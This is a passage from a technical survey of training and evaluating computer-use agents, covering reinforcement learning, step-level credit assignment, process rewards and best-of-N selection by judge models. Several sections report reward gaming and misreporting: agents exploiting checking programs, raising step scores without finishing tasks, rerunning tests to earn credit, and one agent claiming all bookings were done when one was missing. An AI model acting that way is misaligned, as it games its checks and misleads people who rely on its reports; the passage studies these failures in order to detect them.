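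### Slow computers and stale attempts

Running the attempts takes most of the training time, because each step waits for the model to write its response and for the computer to react. Qwen-CUA's final run made at most 2.6 million attempts in five days on up to 2,000 virtual computers, which works out to around five minutes per attempt. Some attempts take far longer than others, so if the trainer waits for a whole batch, one slow attempt can leave hundreds of processors idle.

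Most teams therefore collect attempts and update the model at the same time, on separate machines. UI-TARS-2's trainer starts an update as soon as enough attempts have finished, while the rest keep running and go into a later update. As a result, some attempts come from an outdated model. Qwen-CUA's system allows that model to be at most four updates behind the current one, and ComputerRL's system limits how many old attempts it stores.

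A mismatch can arise even without a delay, because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model may round numbers differently and so give slightly different probabilities for the same token. Amazon AGI Lab found that these differences can compound over long attempts. It suggests using the same numerical precision in both systems and correcting the remaining differences with importance ratios, capped so that no token gets an extreme weight.

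For each task, Qwen-CUA's system starts up to 20 attempts, discards those that fail for technical reasons such as a timeout or a malformed command, and uses the first 16 valid ones. If "first" means first to finish, this rule favours short attempts, and on long tasks it could remove the attempts the agent most needs to learn from. A developer should check whether the attempts the system discards are longer than those it keeps.

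Qwen-CUA's final run used 512 Nvidia H200 processors for about five days, or 61,440 processor-hours. The smaller CUA-Gym model took about 23,040. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, these runs would cost about $184,000 and $69,000, excluding the virtual computers, supervised training and failed experiments. Few developers can afford to repeat such a run several times, so most results come from a single run.

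Work from late 2026 tries to remove the need for groups. In the experiments in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes a single attempt at each task, and the trainer compares the result with a running record of earlier outcomes on the same task, so no attempt has to wait for 15 others. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* also compares two optimizers, the rules that turn feedback into changes to the model's weights. Adam, the common choice, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole and makes the change about equally strong in all its main directions, which prevents a few directions from dominating.

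Ruan and colleagues trained two small models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, to fix software bugs. Several training runs with the Adam optimizer declined or collapsed. Their full method, which combines the Muon optimizer with capped importance ratios and penalties for long responses and tool errors, succeeded more often than simpler methods did with either optimizer. But they measured success on the training tasks in selected runs, and they changed several things at once. The tasks also involved code rather than a graphical interface. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title, although Muon looks worth testing if a computer-use agent's training becomes unstable.

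### Repeatability and longer tasks

None of these computer-use studies reports pass^k before and after reinforcement learning, so none directly shows that training made an agent's results more repeatable. Lv and colleagues report pass@k instead. They also tested their final agent four times, and its overall score varied by only 0.7 points. However, an average can stay steady even when many individual tasks switch between success and failure.

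Training may improve reliability because calibration selects tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. In the ten-run test by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, about 42% of OSWorld tasks were solved in some runs but not others. If training raises the success rate on such a task from 50% to 90%, pass^3 rises from 12.5% to 73%. Falling entropy could also make results more consistent, because the agent would make the same choices more often, but it might then fail consistently.

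The closest direct evidence comes from supervised training of agents that work in a text terminal. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained agents on longer stretches of example trajectories. Tripling the length of these stretches raised the number of tasks solved at least once from 24 to 29, and the number solved at least eight times from 2 to 6. Lengthening them further mostly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve. This suggests that supervised training can improve repeatability, at least in a terminal. A study of reinforcement learning could also report how many tasks the agent solves at least once and how many it solves at least eight times.

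The evidence on longer tasks is also indirect. On OSWorld 2.0, Qwen-CUA can work for much longer than the 100 steps allowed in its reinforcement learning, but it had also learned from long human demonstrations, which may be why. ComputerRL's gains on workflows across applications are encouraging, but those workflows come from the original OSWorld and are fairly short. Lv and colleagues stopped attempts at 50 steps and list very long workflows as a limitation of their study.

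A team with Qwen-CUA's resources could settle both questions by testing two versions of the model on OSWorld 2.0, one from just before reinforcement learning and one from just after. Three runs of each version would take 648 attempts in total. These would be longer than the attempts used in training, but a single training update uses 2,048.

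## Giving credit to individual steps

Suppose an agent files a simpler version of the expense claim in 100 steps. At step 60 it enters the nightly charge from the Airbnb receipt, $1,846.00, instead of the total, $2,353.99. It does everything else correctly, submits the claim at step 100 and scores 0. If two of the eight attempts in its group succeeded, this attempt has a group-relative advantage of −0.58. Training applies that figure to all 100 steps, so it discourages the 99 correct steps as strongly as the wrong one.

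With enough attempts, the terminal reward can still single out step 60, but until then chance produces similar patterns at other steps. Say the agent makes 16 attempts, enters the right total in eight of them and succeeds in four of those eight. Along the way it also makes choices that don't matter, such as whether to scroll with the mouse or the keyboard. If one of these also splits the attempts eight and eight, the chance that all four successes fall on the same side is

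2 × C(8, 4) / C(16, 4) = 1/13.

With 99 such choices, seven or eight would look exactly as decisive as the one that mattered. A second group of attempts with the same pattern would rule out nearly all of these false leads, but if the agent rarely completes the task, getting four more successes may take a long time.

### Balancing long and short attempts

If each step becomes a separate training example, a 100-step attempt supplies five times as many examples as a 20-step one. To correct for this, *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes STEPO (Step-Level Policy Optimization), which divides the attempt's advantage A by its number of steps T, so each step gets A/T.

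| | Short success | Long failure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 100 |
| Advantage of the attempt | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Total over all steps without correction | +34.6 | −57.7 |
| Weight of each step under STEPO | +0.087 | −0.0058 |
| Total over all steps under STEPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Without the correction, the failure outweighs the success, even though the failure's advantage is only a third as large. Failures do tend to be long. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports that the failed attempts of EvoCUA-8B, the smaller EvoCUA model, are on average about 2.8 times as long as its successes. In a group with two 20-step successes and six 56-step failures, the uncorrected totals are +69 for the successes and −194 for the failures. Such an update mostly makes the actions the agent took less likely, without favouring any particular replacement.

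STEPO restores the balance between attempts but doesn't identify which step went wrong. Step 60 still gets the same weight as its neighbours, a fifth of what it would get in a 20-step failure. Xue, Peng and colleagues see this as a benefit, because short successes get the most reinforcement per step and a struggling agent has room to explore. But it could also teach an agent to prolong failed attempts, since extra steps reduce the penalty on each one.

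The trial of STEPO used OpenCUA-32B, an open computer-use model. STEPO did clearly better than GRPO, but the GRPO version was trained only on the final transcript of each attempt, which no longer contained most of the earlier screenshots. The trial therefore supports training on every step, but it doesn't show that dividing by length helps. Testing that would take a comparison with a version that trains on every step without the division. STEPO also takes a lot of compute because it multiplies the number of model updates.

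*EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses STEPO in a full training run and reports 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified, against 56.7% for the first EvoCUA. This comparison doesn't isolate STEPO's effect, because the new system also filters tasks by difficulty, replays rare successes on hard tasks, includes a controlled share of impossible tasks and collects attempts while the model trains.

Any of these could explain much of the 6.5-point difference. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, choosing tasks of useful difficulty added 5 points by itself, though with a smaller model. Wang and colleagues reached 62.1% with a 35-billion-parameter model that gave every step in an attempt the same credit. That is only about four tasks short of 63.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So STEPO may be a sensible way to weight the data, but how much it contributed to the 63.2% is unknown.

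### Learning from the point of error

The first EvoCUA was more direct about step 60. Xue, Peng and colleagues compared each failed attempt with a successful one at the same or an equivalent task. They looked for the first step at which the two agents acted differently even though their computers were in equivalent states. From that step they built two pairs of responses:

- At step 60, the preferred response enters $2,353.99 and the rejected one enters $1,846.00.
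- At step 61, the preferred response notices that something is wrong and plans a repair, and the rejected one carries on regardless.

The second pair matters for long tasks because it trains the agent to recover from its own mistakes. The preferred responses come from the successful attempt, or from another model if nothing in that attempt matches.

The agent then learns from the pairs through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). If w is the preferred response, l the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a fixed reference model, the loss for one pair is

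−log σ(β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β is a constant that sets how strongly the pair counts. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. This kind of training doesn't require new attempts, so the computers can stand idle while the model learns.

Xue, Peng and colleagues added the stages of training one at a time and measured the gain from each, in percentage points on OSWorld-Verified.

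| Stage added | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Wider set of mouse and keyboard actions | +4.84 | Not needed |
| Supervised start on about 1,000 trajectories | +2.62 | +2.14 |
| Fine-tuning on the agent's own successes | +3.13 | +3.69 |
| Preference pairs from errors | +3.21 | +3.02 |
| Another round of the last two stages | +1.90 | +1.82 |

The first model rose from 41.0% to 56.7%, and preference pairs account for about a fifth of that gain. Two runs could easily differ by 2 points by chance, so if each figure comes from a single run, the similar gain on the second model is reassuring. An early version of OpenCUA-72B gained 8.12 points without preference pairs, through three rounds of fine-tuning on successes alone with a million training samples.

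The method's weakness is that it assumes the first difference from the reference is the error. An agent that opens the bank record before the mailbox may differ from the reference without doing anything wrong, and office tasks can often be done in many orders. Successful attempts also contain useless steps. Xue, Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning without aggressively filtering out these steps made the model fragile, and it could end up clicking the same spot endlessly.

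A more reliable test is to remove a step and see whether the task still succeeds. *TrajEvolve* (2026) does this for successful attempts in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. One replayed attempt contained four valid actions that contributed nothing. If each replay took five minutes on a desktop, testing every step of a 100-step attempt would take about eight hours. Removing steps doesn't help with failed attempts, so *TrajEvolve* trains a separate model to find the first error in those.

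Another approach compares what happened after different actions from the same state. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula, which applies the group-relative advantage to steps that share a context. A step whose context occurs only once gets no signal. Most steps on a desktop would have this problem, because even two fresh copies of the same starting state can produce different screenshots. *AdaStep* (2026), which refines this method, leaves partially observable environments as an open problem.

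### Scoring each step

A *process reward* is a score for a single step. In mathematics, researchers can train a model to give such scores by checking which partial solutions lead to the right answer. Steps in computer use are harder to score because, as *StainFlow* (2026) notes, an action may prove useful only much later.

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model to score individual steps. In each of ten rounds, the current agent attempts 256 web tasks, taking at most 20 steps on each. The system saves the states from attempts that ended with an answer, right or wrong. The agent then proposes a group of new actions for each saved state, but the system doesn't carry them out. The scoring model receives the request, the list of earlier actions and the current screenshot, with a red mark where the proposed action would land. It predicts what would happen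 and judges the action correct or incorrect. Its instructions are to reject an action that misses its target, relies on something not on the screen, repeats earlier work or makes no progress.

Suppose the agent proposes eight actions at step 60, and the scorer accepts only the two that enter the right total. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. These are the same numbers as for whole attempts, but they now apply only to the decision at step 60, not to the 59 steps before it.

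He and colleagues trained two small models and compared the method with two others. One fine-tunes the agent on its own successful attempts. The other also compares actions at each state, but rewards only those that match what the agent did in a successful attempt. GPT-5 judged the final results.

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no further training | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
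| Fine-tuning on successes | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Reward for matching a successful attempt | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no further training | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| Reward for matching a successful attempt | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| PRO-CUA | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

An ablation with the 4B model on WebVoyager helps to separate the effect of the scorer from that of the data. When training used only states from successful attempts, the matching rule reached 34.7% and the model scorers reached 36.6% and 36.8%, so the scorer itself added about 2 points. The other 6 or so points of PRO-CUA's lead over the rule appeared when PRO-CUA could also train on states from failed attempts, for which the rule has no reference action. Most of the benefit seems to come from having more usable data,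 including states in which something has already gone wrong.

None of the comparisons uses reinforcement learning with a reward given only at the end of the task, so they don't show that step scores work better than an end-of-task reward. The tasks are also short and limited to the web.

### When the scorer is wrong

A scorer that makes random mistakes mainly slows training down. If it rejects 20% of good actions and approves 20% of bad ones, the agent still gets 60% of the true difference in reward, and the mistakes average out over many states. A uniformly strict or lenient scorer also does little harm, because the trainer subtracts the group's average reward. This is what He and colleagues observed with their two scorers. GPT-5 mini gave an average reward of about 0.5 and the small Qwen3-VL-4B gave more than 0.7, but the resulting agents scored almost the same.

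Mistakes that always go in the same direction are more serious. PRO-CUA's scorer gets only the current screenshot, and the Airbnb receipt was on the screen long before step 60. Unless the history records the total, the scorer cannot tell which figure is right. If it approves the six actions that enter $1,846.00 and rejects the two that enter $2,353.99, the right actions get −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58, and more training strengthens the error. The two scorers in the experiment shared this limitation, so we can learn little about it from their agreement. The instruction to reject repeated work could also discourage an agent from reopening the receipt to check.

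Finding the decisive error in a completed attempt is difficult even with the whole record. In *My FAULT* (2026), agents diagnosed their own failures. In 82 of 300 failed attempts, the agent gave its largest penalty to the same step that an independent model judge picked. This is better than chance, but the attempts had at most 30 steps.

Before training on the scores, developers can compare them with human labels to measure such errors. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) provides more than 67,000 human annotations of individual steps from over 300 long computer-use tasks.

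### More informative environments

A developer can make the practice environment easier to learn from instead of changing how credit is divided. *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) tests two kinds of extra feedback. Action guidance suggests a valid next step, and observation enrichment adds facts about the state, such as how much of the task is complete. In the expense claim example, a practice form could report that the amount entered doesn't match the bank record. The agent would then learn of the mismatch at step 61, when it could still correct the claim.

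Based on early trials, Yuan, Jin and Cao gave agents action guidance in the first half of training and richer observations in the second. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B this way with three reinforcement learning algorithms, applying the extra feedback with a probability of 0.5, and tested the agents without it. The tasks were SciWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, and BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls over several turns. The average score rose by 2.8 points across the six combinations of model and algorithm, and by about 5 points on SciWorld alone, so the benefit lasted after the extra feedback stopped.

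With the extra feedback, however, all three versions of the smaller model did worse on BFCL tasks where the user had left out essential information, and one fell from 41% to 34%. Yuan, Jin and Cao suspect that the hints made the agents too ready to act when they should have asked. The larger model did as well as before or better on these tasks, so the effect isn't consistent. It could still matter for computer-use agents, which already have trouble asking for missing evidence.

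All attempts in a group should get the same help. If only some get a hint, those will tend to succeed, and the trainer will reward everything the agent did in them. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for agents that use screenshots. *Environments as Scaffold* also reports the best score from repeated tests during training, which makes all its results look somewhat better than they are.

### The case for terminal rewards alone

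*Qwen-CUA* uses no hand-designed step rewards, and its 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified is far above any score reported for the step-level methods here. This shows that an agent can score very well without step scores. It doesn't show that terminal rewards are better, because Qwen-CUA's base model and data are also much stronger.

If a program can check the result, a terminal reward has two advantages over scoring each step. The agent has no learned scorer to exploit, and it can find solutions that nobody expected, such as a script that fills in the whole claim at once. A rule that compares each action with a reference would give that script no reward, and a model scorer might give it a low score because it is unfamiliar.

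Supporters of step rewards can reply that agents can also exploit a checking program, as the =1\*1 formulas in the euro task showed. *OSWorld-Pro* argues that this problem will get worse as agents become better at reaching a correct final state by undesirable means. Supporters can also reply, more importantly for long tasks, that a terminal reward gives the agent nothing to learn from if all 16 attempts at a workflow fail with the same score, even if one went wrong at step 5 and another at step 95.

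Partial credit addresses part of this problem without a step scorer. A model can then trace each failed check to the steps responsible, as *DRACO* (2026) does with the items of a grading rubric. In the expense claim, the model would trace the failed check on the amount to step 60. It can still pick the wrong step, especially since DRACO's instructions require it to pick at least one for every item, but the agent cannot raise its total score by taking steps that merely look good to the model.

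Terminal rewards are therefore the better starting point for tasks that the agent already sometimes completes. Step scores are most worth trying on tasks where every attempt in a group fails, and only with a check on whether they improve completion.

### High step scores without completed tasks

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives an example of how rewarding individual steps can hurt performance. It trains a video-editing agent with a process reward for each turn as well as an outcome reward. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising but the outcome reward had begun to fall. By the end, 44.1% of attempts ran out of room before delivering a result, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on outcomes alone.

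When step rewards add up, a long failed attempt can earn more than a short success. For example, if each approved step earns 0.01 and finishing the task earns another 0.5, a 20-step success earns 0.7, while a 100-step attempt that never finishes can earn 1.0. PRO-CUA avoids this problem because it compares actions at one state and never adds up their scores.

The video-editing researchers fixed most of the damage by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four task types, the agent then did about as well as with outcome rewards alone (0.568 against 0.559). On the fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone. The process reward was therefore useful early in training, as long as it was removed soon enough.

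*AREX* (2026), which trains a research agent, pays its bonus for important steps only when the final result is valid. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses a different trick, in which an agent reruns the same test several times so that a judge will credit it with persistence. The paper adds simple programs that can only subtract reward, for repeated or empty commands, so the agent can't exploit them to earn more.

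Step scores, like any other training reward, need to be compared with a trusted test. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends keeping process and outcome scores separate, because an agent can work well and still fail when a website blocks it. If step scores rise while completion stays flat, it helps to check the share of attempts that hit the step limit, the length of failed attempts, the number of repeated actions, and the highest-scoring steps from failed attempts. If those steps are mostly checks that look careful but change nothing, the agent is learning to raise its step scores without getting closer to completing the task.

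## Running a task several times and selecting one result

A developer who can't retrain a model can still take advantage of the fact that its attempts at the same task often end differently. The system runs the task several times and keeps one result:

1. It makes N copies of the computer's starting state, usually as virtual machines.
2. The agent attempts the task once on each copy.
3. A model summarizes what each attempt changed.
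4. A judge, which has no access to the official scoring program, compares the attempts and picks one.
5. The system delivers the chosen result and deletes the other copies.

The judge sees only finished attempts, whereas other methods choose among possible actions at each step.

The selected result is easy to deliver if the user can take over the virtual machine that produced it. If the result must be on the user's own computer, the system has to copy the files across or repeat the actions there. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) warns that repeated actions can go wrong because the computer may respond differently the second time.

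### When selection helps

After N attempts at every task, some tasks have only successes, some have only failures, and the rest have mixed results. The judge's choice matters only for the mixed tasks. Let A be the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeded and M the share with mixed results. Within the mixed tasks, let s be the average success rate of an attempt and q the share on which the judge picks a success. Then

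average score of one attempt = A + Ms

score after selection = A + Mq

pass@N = A + M,

where pass@N is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. The gain from selection is M(q − s). Picking at random gives q = s and no gain, so a judge can be right on most mixed tasks and still add little.

Errors by the judge do the most harm on hard tasks. Suppose a system makes ten attempts at a task, and a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, with independent errors. The system then picks at random among the accepted attempts, or among all ten if the judge accepts none.

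| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Ten attempts, perfect judge | Ten attempts, this judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 25% |
| 30% | 97% | 78% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Wrongly accepted attempts are a problem here, as they are when a judge gives rewards during training. Only 32% of the accepted attempts in the top row are real successes, so even a thousand attempts would not raise the success rate above 32%.

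Some published gains don't account for the judge's errors. Gupta and colleagues report that "best-of-N selection" with four attempts raised their web agent's score on the WebVoyager benchmark from 78.2% to 94.7%. But the same model selected the attempts and scored the benchmark, so its choices could not be wrong by that measure. The 94.7% is pass@4, the share of tasks where at least one of the four attempts was scored as a success, which is an upper limit on what a separate judge could achieve.

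### How Behavior Judge works

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes Behavior Judge, which first turns each attempt into a "behavior narrative", a list of facts about what the agent changed. For every step, a vision-language model receives the screenshot before the action, the action and a screenshot taken three seconds afterwards. If the action used the pointer, the system marks the target position on the first screenshot and also gives the model an enlarged crop of the area around the pointer in the second.

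The crop helps because an agent may click next to the Save button and carry on as if it had saved the file. A judge that relied on the agent's account would not notice the mistake. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for computer use, found that their main failure was accepting incomplete tasks, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen.

The judge then receives the narratives of all the attempts in one prompt, each with its first and last screenshots, and answers with the number of the best attempt. Its instructions are to cite specific facts, compare the attempts on them, and check that values match the request exactly. If one attempt enters $1,846.00 in the expense claim and another enters $2,353.99, the difference should be easy to see. But the judge can tell which amount is right only if a narrative includes the total the agent saw when it opened the receipt.

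Some of the instructions look tailored to OSWorld's tasks, such as the rule that an agent must close Chrome's settings tab for changes to take effect. The judge may therefore do somewhat better on this benchmark than it would on unfamiliar work.

The attempts come from Agent S3, a harness that Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and their coauthors built by simplifying the earlier Agent S2. Agent S2 used one component to plan subgoals and another to carry them out. Agent S3 has no separate planner, so it can revise its plan at any step. It can also hand a job to a coding agent, which writes and runs scripts for up to 20 steps and returns a summary with a list of things to check on the screen. With GPT-5, removing the planner raised the OSWorld score from 48.8% to 57.9%, and adding the coding agent raised it to 62.6%. The average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 15.

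### Results on OSWorld

Each row of the table uses ten attempts per task, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Model making the attempts | Average of one attempt | After selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 33.3% | 51.5% | 18.2 points |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% | 10.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% | 7.3 points |

The best score, 72.6%, came from five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5. This is higher than the human score of 72.36%, but the difference is less than one task. Selecting from three attempts per task raised GPT-5's score from 50.2% to 56.6% on Windows Agent Arena and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

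Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also adapted WebJudge, a judge for web tasks that agrees with people about 85% of the time. The adapted version scored each attempt on its own, from 1 to 5, and kept the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. On the same GPT-5 Mini attempts, it reached only 50.4%, 0.6 points above the average single attempt.

With ten attempts and five possible scores, some ties are inevitable. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), four answers have an average quality of 0.74, and the best has a quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, its choice has an expected quality of 0.74. The judge may still look accurate over the whole dataset because it can tell easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't rank answers to the same question.

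WebJudge and Behavior Judge also take different inputs, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing attempts together. A further experiment with the ten GPT-5 Mini attempts helps separate these two effects, because it kept the joint comparison and varied only the judge's input.

| What the judge saw | Score after selection |
|---|---|
| Five screenshots from each attempt | 56.0% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |
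| A caption for every screenshot | 56.8% |
| Behavior narratives | 60.2% |

Even the short summaries raised the score by 5 points, so joint comparison probably explains a good part of the advantage over WebJudge. Describing changes instead of single screenshots added another 3.4 points, or about 12 tasks.

The researchers also tried a tournament in which the judge compared two attempts at a time. Comparing all the attempts at once scored 0.9 to 4.4 points higher than the tournament for two to five attempts, and needed fewer model calls. Requiring the judge to cite facts added about 1 point, which could be chance.

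A developer with a small budget might run the attempts on a cheap model and pay for a better judge. When Qwen3-VL-30B made the attempts, wrote the narratives and judged them, selection reached 40.9%. Using GPT-5 only to write the narratives gave 44.7%, and using it only as the judge gave 49.4%, so the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of narrative writer.

### How much of the possible gain the judge captured

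The paper doesn't give pass@10 for the GPT-5 agent, but it can be calculated from the paper's other figures. On 159 of the 361 tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and the judge picked a success on 78.4% of these, or about 125. Its picks succeeded on 69.9% of all tasks, or about 252, so the other 127 or 128 successes must be on tasks where every attempt succeeded. Adding the 159 mixed tasks to these gives a pass@10 of about 79%, which agrees with the roughly 78% that *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* measured for the same agent.

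A perfect judge would therefore have gained about 16.8 points over the average single attempt. Behavior Judge gained 7.3 points, or 43% of that. Its 78.4% accuracy on mixed tasks also looks less impressive given that picking at random would have been right on about 62% of them (s ≈ 0.62).

This calculation requires figures from the same attempts. The paper's pass@4 of 74.7% for GPT-5 covers only four attempts, so comparing it with the ten-attempt score would wrongly suggest that the judge captured 60% of the possible gain. The four-attempt figures also vary. One table gives a score of 66.5% after selection, and another, apparently for the same setup, gives 68.0%. With a pass@4 of 74.7%, the judge would have captured 32% of the possible gain based on the first score and 45% based on the second.

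People then reviewed the 35 mixed tasks on which the official programs had rejected the judge's choice. They found 12 real errors and concluded that the programs had rejected valid work in the other 23. Counting those 23 as successes raises the judge's accuracy on mixed tasks to 92.8% and the overall score to 76.3%. But nobody reviewed the choices the programs had accepted, so the review could only raise the score. The 76.3% also isn't comparable with the single-attempt score of 62.6%, which would rise too if people regraded those attempts.

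Eight of the 12 errors came from false statements in the narratives. In one photo-editing task, the model missed a minus sign and reported that the agent had set the vibrancy to 17 when it was −17. The other four errors involved the coding agent. One of these tasks was to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A". In one attempt, the agent did this with code, checked the result and stopped. In another attempt, the agent didn't notice that the code had worked and started doing the task again by hand. The judge preferred the second attempt, probably because its narrative was longer and more convincing.

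*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) tested another judge on a fixed pool of attempts at 113 AndroidWorld phone tasks. With eight attempts per task, selection by this judge reached 65.5%, compared with 69.9% for a perfect judge, and captured about 69% of the possible gain. This result is better than Behavior Judge's, but the attempts and tasks were different, so it doesn't show that this is a better judge.

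### Judging long attempts

Behavior Judge's attempts had at most 100 steps. To test judges on longer tasks, *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of similar desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps. It then swapped the instructions within each pair, so each recording became a failed attempt at the other task. These failures look like finished work but break some requirement, such as a logo that contains a pentagon instead of a triangle.

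On the harder part of the test, GPT-5.5 did best when it could search through the recording with tools. It accepted 71.8% of the successes and rejected 90.0% of the failures. Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole recording at once, accepted 93.8% of the successes but rejected only 61.5% of the failures. The averages of these rates are close, at 80.9% and 77.6%, but GPT-5.5 would be much better for selecting a result when successes are rare. If 5% of attempts succeed, 27% of the attempts GPT-5.5 accepts would be real successes, compared with 11% for Qwen. Ordinary failures should be easier to spot than these near misses, so both figures are probably too low.

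Tools raised GPT-5.5's average from 68.6% to 80.9% but lowered Qwen's from 77.6% to 70.4%. Judges were worst at recognizing harmful side effects. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which a message had gone to the wrong Slack channel.

A judge has more chances to make mistakes when it compares many long attempts. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for research agents, found that judges were less accurate when they had to find one correct attempt among several faulty ones than when they chose between two. Accuracy fell most when they had to compare how the agents had worked over long trajectories. This matters for OSWorld 2.0, where the judge's prompt could contain thousands of steps from ten attempts.

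The judge could instead inspect the finished work. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a list of requirements from the request, without seeing the attempt. Other models then run programs and inspect files in the final state to check each requirement. The system never counts a requirement as passed if they can't check it.

Sun and colleagues tested this on five existing attempts at each of 89 tasks in a text terminal. All five attempts had succeeded on 50 tasks and all had failed on three, so the choice of attempt mattered only on the other 36. Checking the final state found a successful attempt on 30 of those. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which runs a tournament between attempts based on their transcripts, found one on 24 with the same underlying model. But Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place had succeeded.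 A real system would have to pick one of the tied attempts, so its advantage could be smaller.

Final-state checks should also work on desktops if the system keeps each virtual machine until the judge has finished. The checker in *Agentic Reward Modeling* can read files and pages but cannot change anything, so it can check the same machine several times without restoring it.

### Cost and running time

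In the Behavior Judge experiments, a single GPT-5 attempt cost $0.72 on average, writing the narrative cost $0.11, and the final comparison cost $0.03. If the $0.11 covers one attempt, ten attempts with selection cost about $8.33 per task, nearly 12 times as much as one attempt. Selection increased the number of completed tasks by about 26 out of 361, so each additional success cost about $104.

The agents can work in parallel, but the user has to wait for the slowest one. An attempt took 15 minutes on average, the narratives added about 7 minutes and the comparison added about 4, though the median comparison took under a minute. The full experiment of 3,610 attempts took 17 hours and 33 minutes on four host machines, each able to run 40 virtual computers at once.

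Most of the benefit came from the first few attempts. Four GPT-5 attempts of 50 steps each, twice the step budget of one 100-step attempt, gained 4.3 points over a single agent. Ten attempts with ten times the budget gained 6.4 points in the same test. When the total budget was small, a single agent did best, because dividing the steps left each attempt too few to finish. With GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 together, four attempts scored 71.6% and ten scored 72.6%. Three or four attempts are therefore a good starting point for developers.

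Adding more models can raise pass@4, the upper limit on the score, without raising the score itself. One attempt each by GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 gave the highest pass@4 of any combination, 80.5%, but scored only 68.4% after the judge selected among the attempts. Four attempts by Opus 4.5 alone had a pass@4 of 74.5% and scored 69.9% after selection.

Repeated attempts are far more expensive on long tasks. At the prices *OSWorld 2.0* reports, ten attempts at one workflow would cost about $724 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $255 with GPT-5.5.

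### Does selection still help stronger agents?

In the Behavior Judge results, the gain from selecting one of several runs fell from 18.2 to 10.4 to 7.3 points as the agent improved. Some of this drop is inevitable because a better agent has fewer failures to fix. The gain as a share of failures fell less, from 27% to 21% to 20%.

By August 2026, Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% from a single attempt, well above Behavior Judge's best score. If selecting among several attempts also fixed a fifth of Fable 5's failures, its score would rise by about 3 points. The gain could be smaller, since some of the remaining failures are due to faults in the tasks or grading.

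Even strong agents still have mixed results on harder tasks. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra three times on tasks that involve programming games. Astra solved 11 tasks on the first attempt and 18 at least once, which raised the cumulative score from 37.9% to 62.1%. But the first attempt seems to have been unlucky. Astra solved ten tasks every time and eight once or twice, so its average over the three attempts must have been between about 44% and 52%. A perfect judge, which would pick a successful attempt whenever there was one, would have gained 10 to 18 points over that average, rather than the 24 points gained over the first attempt.

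None of these tests compares the gain from selection before and after reinforcement learning. Training could reduce that gain if it makes an agent's attempts more alike, since fewer tasks would then have both successful and failed attempts to choose from.

No published work seems to have tested selection on OSWorld 2.0 either. The completion rate of about 20% leaves plenty of room to improve, but false positives do the most damage when success rates are low. Selection can't help on a workflow where every attempt misses the same late message. Before building a judge, a developer could check how many of the 108 workflows have both successful and failed attempts. Running GPT-5.5 three times on each would cost about $8,300.

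Simular, the company behind Behavior Judge, illustrates its newer agent Sai's performance on OSWorld 2.0 with an example in which Sai checked its work within a single attempt. Sai reread four saved vaccination bookings before finishing. Claude Opus 4.7 made only three bookings but reported that everything was booked. Choosing among several attempts could have fixed Opus 4.7's mistake only if another attempt had made all four bookings.

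### Selection and repeatability

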